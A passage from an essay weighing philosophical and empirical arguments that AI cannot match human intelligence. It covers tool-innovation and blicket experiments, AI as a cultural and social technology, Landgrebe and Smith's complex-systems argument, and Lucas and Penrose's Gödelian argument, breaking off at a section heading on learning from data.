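Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that language models are copying machines of this kind. They class the models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which give people access to what others know. They grant that copying allows some novelty. For example, if you know that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf, you can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But they argue that innovation requires going beyond what is already known,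 usually by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and that no part of a language model's training is designed for this.

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. The researchers gave these problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. To measure imitation, they also asked which object "goes best" with the missing tool, which in this example is the ruler. They asked the models each question six times, once for each possible order of the options.

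| | Picked the associated object when asked what goes best | Picked the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

These are old models, and even in 2023 the results were less clear than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the gap could easily be chance. The children trailed the adults by more than that, and, as *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) points out, nobody concluded that children can't innovate. The weaker models' results are better evidence that the models imitate rather than innovate. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did much worse than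 random guessing, which would have got a third of the answers right. In an earlier version of the work, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the image generator DALL-E 2 drew people using ordinary tools reasonably well but couldn't show how they would use an unusual one.

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of the same type, so that models could not have seen the answers, and added a second misleading object to each. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about 12 points worse than people when it had to name its choice immediately. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked it to assess each object first. In a second experiment, it again assessed each object first and got 86.0 per cent right, compared with 88.2 per cent for people. It recognised that a wig could sweep a floor because its hair resembles bristles, which GPT-3.5 never did. With nine objects to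 choose from and no instruction to assess each one, GPT-4o got 71.0 per cent right, compared with 79.1 per cent for people.

One of the problems GPT-4o got wrong was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80 per cent of people chose a ruler, but GPT-4o tended to choose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without having handled both, it may be hard to learn that a ruler will go through a cucumber. This would support the argument about bodies more than the argument about upbringing, though it is only one question.

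Models do worse on a harder test. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains about 14,000 household problems in which the model must choose both an object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52 per cent of the time, but the right object and part only 18 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open model that is generally worse at reasoning, got both right 26 per cent of the time. Larger models in the same family did only slightly better than medium-sized ones. However, GPT-5.2 generated the problems and their official answers. Qian and colleagues used a language model to screen out problems that had a better solution than the official one, but a sensible choice of another part could still be marked wrong. A low score on this test is not good evidence that people would do better.

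### Working out how a new machine works

Yiu and colleagues' other experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough to start it, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word are both made up, so nobody can solve the task by remembering how such machines work. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked the same question. The models did not find the underlying rules. Some of them cited the researchers' own published articles on blickets, so the task was no longer entirely new to them.

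Later models do far better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six language models a machine and four objects, two of them "nexioms". Depending on the rule, either one nexiom was enough to start the machine or both were necessary. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, so players started with 32 hypotheses to eliminate. They chose which objects to test, saw the result and stopped when they liked. The rule that requires both nexioms is harder to find, because when two objects start the machine, either might have been enough by itself.

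GPT-5 found the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 games under the harder rule and in all 24 under the easier one. Adults succeeded in 34 of 51 and 48 of 51, respectively. Most of the other models did worse than the adults under the harder rule, and DeepSeek's chat model solved only one game of 24. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below "top" humans, but they define top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents built on language models solved both standard versions of the blicket task in every run and differed only on harder versions.

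These results do not fully answer Yiu and colleagues. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, and changing "blicket" to "nexiom" doesn't hide a task that psychologists have described in print since 2000. The players also chose between two rules that the experimenters had named, which is easier than thinking of a rule nobody has mentioned. Still, the 2023 finding was that language models could not do this sort of task, and under both rules GPT-5 got it right more often than the adults did.

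The study also supports part of Gopnik's theory of learning. Under the harder rule, people who ran their own tests identified the nexioms 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for people who only watched someone else's tests. A third group planned their own tests but saw the results of another person's, and succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. People apparently learn best when they see the results of tests they chose. But a language model can also choose tests and see the results, if someone connects it to something it can test.

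### What developers add to the text

Yiu and colleagues limited their question to what a system can learn from text and images alone, but developers also have people rate a current model's answers and then train it to give answers like the ones the raters preferred. Yiu and colleagues accept that this training may itself transmit culture. It resembles an upbringing in at least one respect, since people correct the learner's behaviour as well as giving it things to read.

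Other training relies on checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a model can try thousands of approaches to a programming task and learn from the programs that pass their tests. This is reinforcement learning, and Yiu and colleagues say that some systems of this kind come closer to seeking truth than language models do, although the two they tried on the blicket task were very limited. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than any human player. This shows that a machine can go beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field, but not that it could do the same in biology or politics, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

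Machines can also learn from one another. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents within groups and had them choose a name for something. Each agent scored if it chose the same name as its partner, and remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on shared names that nobody had given them. Agreeing on a name is among the simplest forms of culture, and it falls well short of Tomasello's ratchet, which requires each generation to improve on the last.

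A defender of Yiu and colleagues could say that this proves them right, because developers had to add feedback and experiments to get past imitation. That may be so, but then the limit applies to training on text alone, and those additions removed at least some of it. The new mathematical and scientific results that AI systems have produced are also better evidence on whether they can add to human knowledge than a test that asks them to choose between a ruler and a teapot.

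### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Gopnik later extended the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) compares large models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to libraries. A market price summarises a huge amount of information about what people want and what things cost to make, so a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. Government statistics do something similar for a state. These summaries are "lossy", meaning they leave things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. A language model is a lossy summary of human writing that people can also query and rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants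 wrote.

A summary can leave out details that matter a great deal. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give the example of Chicago's nineteenth-century grain trade, in which merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a more valuable grade, and the farmers who had sold them the good grain felt robbed. Farrell and colleagues also note that central banks reduced the economy to a few key numbers and paid little attention to housing before the 2008 crash.

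Farrell and Shalizi infer that models will tend to do badly with anything new, because a statistical model built to perform well on average gives up some accuracy in rare cases to gain more in common ones. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public comments about proposed government rules. A language model can sort thousands of comments into themes, but it may miss the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of, which is often the most valuable. An official who meets an odd case can also rethink what the policy is for, while an algorithm may just apply its existing categories with misplaced confidence.

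This is a sensible warning about using these systems, but it doesn't establish an inherent limit below the human level. The trade-off implies that rare cases will be harder than common ones, but it doesn't determine how hard they have to be, and a better model can improve on both. Farrell and Shalizi also say that no organism can grasp its environment in full detail, so people rely on lossy summaries as well. Whether a person's or a model's summaries lose more of what matters can vary by task.

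Farrell and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They say intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models, they argue, only sample from patterns in what people have written, and making them bigger won't change this. They think we mistake chatbots for agents because we are used to learning from stories about characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. But they concede that an artificial system could in principle do everything an agent does, since human brains do.

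One reply is that the same thing can be both a social technology and an agent. Farrell and colleagues mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood, though they treat this as a sign of how easily we mistake institutions for agents. Yet besides processing information, a company signs contracts, sues its rivals and closes factories, sometimes against the wishes of most people who work there. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as having an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" made them sound too human. Something can therefore have large effects that nobody chose without having goals in the way a person does, and those effects are what matter for control.

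Some of the confusion here comes from the word "agent". Engineers call a system an agent if it works through a task with tools, even if it never invents goals of its own. A language model connected to a browser still summarises a great deal of human writing, but it can also book a flight or delete a file. It is fair to call it a social technology, but we can't tell from that label which tasks it will fail at.

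## The argument that living minds cannot be modelled

Engineers could in principle answer the arguments about bodies and upbringing by building a robot and raising it among people. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think this would fail too. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025, first published in 2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They are strict materialists, so the argument doesn't rely on a soul. They think the brain is a kind of physical system that mathematics can't capture, and that computers can do only what mathematics can capture.

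By AGI they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. To match human intelligence, a machine would have to run an adequate model of the system that produces it.
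4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
5. Therefore no machine will ever be an AGI.

The argument fails without premise 3, which is easy to overlook. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the first edition of the book, according to which the only way to engineer such a machine is to "create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system".

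Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A computer chip with billions of transistors is complicated, but it is a logic system. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. The system draws energy from outside, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its context, tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic.

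Biology offers some good examples for this argument. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped all the connections between them, but *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that they still couldn't model its behaviour. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) accepts the impossibility argument but not the conclusion that AI is nothing to fear. He repeats Landgrebe and Smith's point that nobody can model even an archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

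### A gamble that most people lose

Roughly, a process is ergodic if you learn the same thing from watching one case for a long time as from looking at many cases at once. If X(t) is the quantity you care about at time t, then in an ergodic process

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time along a single path, and the right side is the average over all possible paths. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the example of a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Over a long enough period, each molecule spends equal time in equal volumes of the bottle, so you could work out how all the molecules are spread by following one of them. They say this is no longer true if you heat or shake the bottle.

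They borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor across many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But over a long run a single player wins about as often as she loses, so her typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

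and she loses about 5 per cent a round. Suppose four people start with $100 each, and the four possible sequences of two tosses happen to one person each. They end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. About six players in seven have less than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average.

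The gamble shows that an average over many cases can be a very poor guide to any one of them, but not that machines can't learn non-ergodic processes. The odds and the two factors never change, so anyone who records a few hundred rounds can estimate them and correctly predict that most players will lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. If so, real systems are hard to learn because their rules keep changing, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't imply that.

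### From distribution shift to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith connect all this to machine learning through distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it later meets. An email filter, one of their earlier examples, is a simple case. Let x be an email, y the correct verdict on it (spam or not), and f the filter. Let the loss ℓ be 1 if the filter is wrong and 0 if it is right. The filter's *empirical risk* on n training emails is

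R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

which here is just the fraction of them that it gets wrong. Its *true risk* is the error rate to expect on new emails from some distribution D:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Training reduces the empirical risk, but users care about the true risk. Statisticians can prove that the two will probably be close if there are enough training examples for the type of model and the new emails come from the same distribution as the old ones. If spammers change their methods, the distribution of emails the filter receives in use (D₁) will differ from the training distribution (D₀), and the proof will no longer apply.

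Landgrebe and Smith argue that D₁ always differs from D₀ for human behaviour, because people do new things, partly in response to the machines themselves. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives the example of driverless cars. Their collective behaviour might change the rules of driving, and then no amount of earlier data would be enough to train them. Landgrebe and Smith infer that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour, and a model trained on an inadequate sample is not guaranteed to work in new situations. They define intelligence as the ability to cope with new situations, so they conclude that no machine will have it.

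This last step doesn't follow, because a system without a guarantee may still work. The filter may catch a new kind of spam because the messages still ask for bank details. How much the distributions differ also matters. When the loss is always between 0 and 1, the true risk under D₁ can exceed the true risk under D₀ by at most the total variation distance between D₀ and D₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is 0.05, a filter that is wrong 2 per cent of the time under D₀ will be wrong at most 7 per cent of the time under D₁. For something as varied as conversation, the distance may be close to 1, which makes the bound useless but doesn't imply that the system will fail. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith do not estimate the size of the shift for any human task.

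The formulas also describe a model that stays the same after training, but developers can retrain a filter every day, and an agent can look up what has changed before it acts. Neither helps if things change faster than anyone can collect data about them, and whether they do depends on the task.

### Replies from mathematics and physics

Some people answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs K, and any margin of error ε, however small. Some neural network g with a single hidden layer satisfies

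|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the universal approximation theorem implies that a big enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas living things face an open-ended and changing range of situations, in which there may be no stable function to learn.

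Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem doesn't show that anyone can build an AGI. Their point about stability is weaker, because a rule that seems to change may be a fixed rule with more inputs. For example, Fjelland recounts their observation that the right length for a pause in conversation depends on whether you are at a memorial dinner, at a cocktail party or among arguing Parisian intellectuals. The rule will seem to change if a program ignores the occasion, but it may stay fixed if the occasion is one of the inputs. The same reply applies to their earlier complaint that dialogue lacks the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on more than the current state. Language models process thousands of earlier words at once for this reason. Landgrebe and Smith could insist that the relevant context has no limit, but people also converse without taking in unlimited context.

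A deeper reply comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis of 1936 holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense that Deutsch intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, and in quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over time according to

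U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. Given H and the starting state, a quantum computer could in principle work out what the brain will do.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics doesn't support it. Their better objection is that nobody has H or the starting state. A brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and there is no way to measure all of this. So even if a brain can be simulated in principle, that doesn't tell anyone how to build the simulation. But this objection concedes a lot, because they explicitly do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew its dynamics. Their limit therefore depends on what people can find out, unlike Turing's result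 that there are questions a digital computer can't answer, which holds however much anyone knows.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But the original brain can't either. If the simulation solved problems as well as the person did, it would already have human-level intelligence.

### Matching an ability without modelling a brain

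Rapaport's main objection is to premise 3. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which requires only the same outputs for the same inputs, from emulating it, which requires producing those outputs in the same way. For example, two programs can both put a list of names in order, one by repeatedly swapping adjacent names and the other by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging the two. He thinks most AI researchers want to simulate human intelligence, so they don't need to emulate a brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we don't understand feathers but can fly.

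Landgrebe and Smith argue that the whole system matters, because drugs and psychiatric illness can seriously impair behaviour even though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This is evidence that a brain needs all its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs those same parts.

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect model. This is slightly unfair, because their book, in a definition Simon quotes, counts an approximate model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. Simon's example of a good approximation is spaceflight. There is no general exact solution for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, yet NASA has brought samples back from an asteroid 200 million miles away and deliberately knocked another asteroid off course. He admits that spaceflight is easier to model than living things, because the bodies involved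 stay the same. But if approximations can be adequate, Landgrebe and Smith have to show for each human ability that no approximation is good enough, which they can't do with a general theory of complex systems.

Simon then distinguishes modelling a particular brain from modelling the kind of thing it is. Nobody can tell days in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate an imaginary hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict what you will choose in a hard case, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of you, or even think in a distinctively human way. Simon gives the example of the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that people made music with even though it could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing.

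*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares any possible computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates the real weather only partially. Landgrebe and Smith mean this as a limitation, but a partial model can evidently be good enough to beat people at a task. The weather is a complex system too, and computer forecasts of it are far better than those people can make by looking at the sky.

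### No known mathematics

Premise 4 could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that nobody ever could. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they cite the halting problem, which is to write a program that decides whether any given program will eventually stop, as an example of mathematical impossibility. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction, which proves that it can't exist. Rapaport points out that they offer no similar proof about complex systems. They do say that the necessary mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

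The 2026 paper gives him some support. Landgrebe and Smith still claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the right models. They also do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. This would explain why the limit is permanent, but a claim about the future of mathematics needs more support than the failures so far.

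Saba finds it very convincing that no *known* mathematics can describe the mind, but he objects to the claim that none ever will. His other objection, that people can build things they can't model, is more damaging because it would hold even if the new mathematics never came. A programmer can write a LISP program that rewrites itself as it runs, even though no general method can predict what all such programs will do. Similarly, developers train language models without a theory that predicts what the finished model will be able to do.

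Landgrebe and Smith can say that a trained network is still a mathematical function, as premise 2 requires. That is true, but the argument then uses "model" in two senses. Everything a computer runs is a mathematical object. It doesn't follow that the object must be a model *of the brain*, or that its makers must have understood the brain before making it.

A program that matches people in conversation must exist in the mathematical sense. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a gigantic lookup table that could hold a suitable reply to everything someone might type in a conversation of limited length. Nobody could build this table, but because such a program exists mathematically, anyone who claims that passing the Turing test is impossible has to argue about the resources needed to find or run one.

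Landgrebe and Smith (2019) applied their argument to conversation in a form that people can now check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they held that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in general. They argued that no known type of model fits dialogue, that nobody could ever collect enough data, and that speakers leave too much unsaid for a machine to learn from their words. By their standard, a machine counts as an AGI only if a person can talk to it about an open-ended variety of topics without making special efforts because it is a machine.

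Millions of people now have written conversations with chatbots that come close to this description, and in 2025 most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests mistook GPT-4.5 for a person. Landgrebe and Smith can correctly reply that five minutes is short, that speech is harder than typing, and that a language model is still only a partial model of language. But the supposedly insurmountable obstacles of 2019 didn't prevent a great deal of progress, and if every success counts as partial, only AGI could show that the two are wrong.

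### How people cope

People also learn from a limited past and then meet situations that differ from it. A child's experience is a sample from some D₀, and her adult life is a D₁. If distribution shift made it impossible to respond well to anything new, people couldn't do so either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. This describes the ability, but their argument needs an explanation of how brains do it and why no computer could.

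Simon reconstructs part of such an account. On this account, if our brains were computers, we could cope with complex systems only by modelling them adequately. Nobody can model them adequately, but we do cope, so our brains are not computers. On this view, people cope by interacting continuously with their surroundings, in ways too intricate for anyone to imitate on a computer.

Simon replies that "cope" could mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then we don't cope. We can't tell whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If coping only means muddling through, then we do cope, but rules of thumb and rough statistics may be enough for that, and computers can use both. He adds that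 being complex and chaotic is not enough to do well, since a hurricane is both.

This doesn't prove that a computer could do everything a person does when surprised. Landgrebe and Smith believe that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that no training data for it could ever exist. If so, machines should do especially badly at physical tasks in places full of unpredictable people, such as driving. In the first edition of their book, they demanded that driverless cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport thought it fairer to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Waymo has for years run taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and its own researchers reported in 2025 that the taxis had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company chooses where its cars operate, and its staff can advise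 a car when it can't handle a situation alone. Even so, the taxis have succeeded in the type of environment where machines should do especially badly if Landgrebe and Smith are right.

### New uses for an engine block

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what things in the environment allow an organism to do. Manufacturers make an engine block to power a car, but you can also use it as a paperweight, keep wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, you can't deduce that the block will crack coconuts from its use as a paperweight, because a paperweight has to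 be heavy but its corners don't matter.

They think that algorithms cannot handle this, because algorithms work with whatever categories and rules their programmers gave them. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. If its program doesn't already represent the block as having hard corners, the robot cannot infer that the block would work. Organisms can find such uses, on their account, because they have to keep themselves alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without food, and nobody had to program that goal. Jaeger and other colleagues added in 2024 that an organism must first pick out what is relevant in an ill-defined situation, and that an algorithm can start only once someone has defined the problem. This is close to what Dreyfus said about human needs, but it applies to every living thing.

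One reply is that finding a new use doesn't require a list. A simple program could print every possible English text in order of length, and any use that anyone could describe would eventually appear. Nearly all of the output would be nonsense, so the difficulty is recognising the good ideas. People also miss most of the uses of an engine block, so Roli and colleagues would have to show that no algorithm can recognise good ideas as well as people do.

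There is also evidence that language models can find unlisted uses for objects. In an experiment by Gjerde and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested sweeping a floor with a wig. A defender of the argument could say that the model only recombined familiar properties, since its training data certainly covered wigs and bristles, but a person who sweeps a floor with a wig is probably doing the same. A stricter test would use a property that nobody has written about. The machine would have to discover it by handling the object, which would require sensors and some way of experimenting.

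Roli and colleagues may still be right that machines don't have goals of their own the way a bacterium does, but that wouldn't by itself limit what machines can do. Accountants find what is relevant in other people's tax returns, even though the goal is the client's. Roli and colleagues could answer that accountants learned to judge relevance by living a life in which things mattered to them. Machines may be able to learn it another way, and the impossibility of listing every use of an engine block doesn't show whether they can.

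## The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from computational intractability

Two other arguments start from proofs, whereas Landgrebe and Smith never proved that nobody can model the mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used one of Kurt Gödel's theorems to argue that no computer can do everything a human mind can. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues allow that the mind may be a kind of computation, but claim to have proved that nobody can produce a human-like program by training on data in a realistic amount of time.

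### Gödel's theorem and what Lucas made of it

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check any proof that uses them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system F that can do simple arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truths. For each F he showed how to construct a statement G, the Gödel sentence of F, which amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which would amount to proving the negation of G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

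F can get most of the way through this reasoning itself. If Con(F) is the arithmetical statement that F is consistent, then F can prove

Con(F) → G

but, if it is consistent, it can't prove G. It follows that a consistent F can't prove Con(F) either, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, because it has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, and someone could write these down as rules and axioms. His argument, which Penrose developed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), goes roughly like this:

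1. Suppose I am a machine, so that the arithmetic I could ever establish is exactly what some formal system F proves.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. F is consistent.
4. So I can see that G is true.
5. I have now established something that F cannot prove, so I am not F.

Lucas concludes that he is not a machine, because his argument applies to any formal system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

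Lucas compared the argument to a game in which his opponent moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent can add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a routine that keeps generating Gödel sentences forever doesn't help the opponent, because the machine with the routine also has a Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person could triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he only has to beat the one machine that is supposed to be his mind.

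Lucas could have used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. In a later essay with the same title as his earlier paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he explained that Gödel's theorem gave him more, because it shows both that there is a statement the machine cannot prove and that the statement is true.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

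Most critics attack step 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that I can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this too. To prove more than F can, I have to know that F is consistent. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical ability might be so long and complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they find that it contradicts another. He thought this made people fallible rather than inconsistent. But he acknowledged that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and that the same could conceivably happen to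 arithmetic. He answered that people are determined to root out any contradiction they discover. But step 3 requires knowing that there are no contradictions left to discover, and this determination doesn't provide that knowledge.

In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but Lucas can't, whether or not he is a machine.

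In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded from the argument that a person may be a machine but, if so, can't know which one. Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it. His conclusion leaves open the possibility that people are machines and share their limits.

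Penrose's stated conclusion in 1994 was more careful than Lucas's. He wrote that mathematicians do not establish truths by a procedure they could know to be sound, that is, to prove only truths. He then argued that an unknowable procedure was implausible. He reasoned that people who built robot mathematicians would know how they had trained them, and so could in principle work out a system F that covered everything the robots would firmly assert. But knowing how a system was trained is not enough to know that it is sound. The developers of language models know the training procedure in full but can't guarantee that a model won't contradict itself.

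Penrose had a second argument, which doesn't require him to check any particular F. Suppose I know that my reasoning is sound, and suppose that I am F. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". Then F′ must be sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. I worked this out by assuming that I am F. F′ is supposed to prove everything I can work out on that assumption, but it can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first supposition causes the trouble. A reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine, so we should give up that certainty rather than the idea that we are machines. Penrose answered that he needed to trust himself only about a restricted class of statements, such as the claim that a certain computation never stops.

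The logician Solomon Feferman, also in 1995, found several technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*, though Penrose said they didn't affect his conclusion. Feferman agreed with Penrose that mathematicians don't think by mechanically deriving theorems, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem was a good reason to believe it.

### What the argument would rule out if it worked

Lucas admitted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question they cannot answer is niggling and even trivial. He cared about it because one difference, however small, is enough to show that minds are not machines. But such a small difference is a poor reason to expect machines to fail at anything people would ask them to do.

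A language model may be able to assert the Gödel sentence. The program follows exact rules, but it sometimes makes mistakes, so the statements it makes in conversation are not the theorems of a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit which sentences it can assert. Lucas would say that such a machine is inconsistent and so ought to assert everything. But a program, like a person, can occasionally contradict itself without drawing every conclusion that follows.

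Lucas and Penrose also left room for artificial minds. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might become unpredictable and have "a mind of its own", but he would then say it was no longer a machine in his sense, however it had been built. Penrose held that brains do something no computer can. Known physics doesn't seem to account for this, so he proposed that an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity would. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that for Penrose the mind may still compute in some sense, but not as a Turing machine does. If that is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

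### A claimed proof about learning from data

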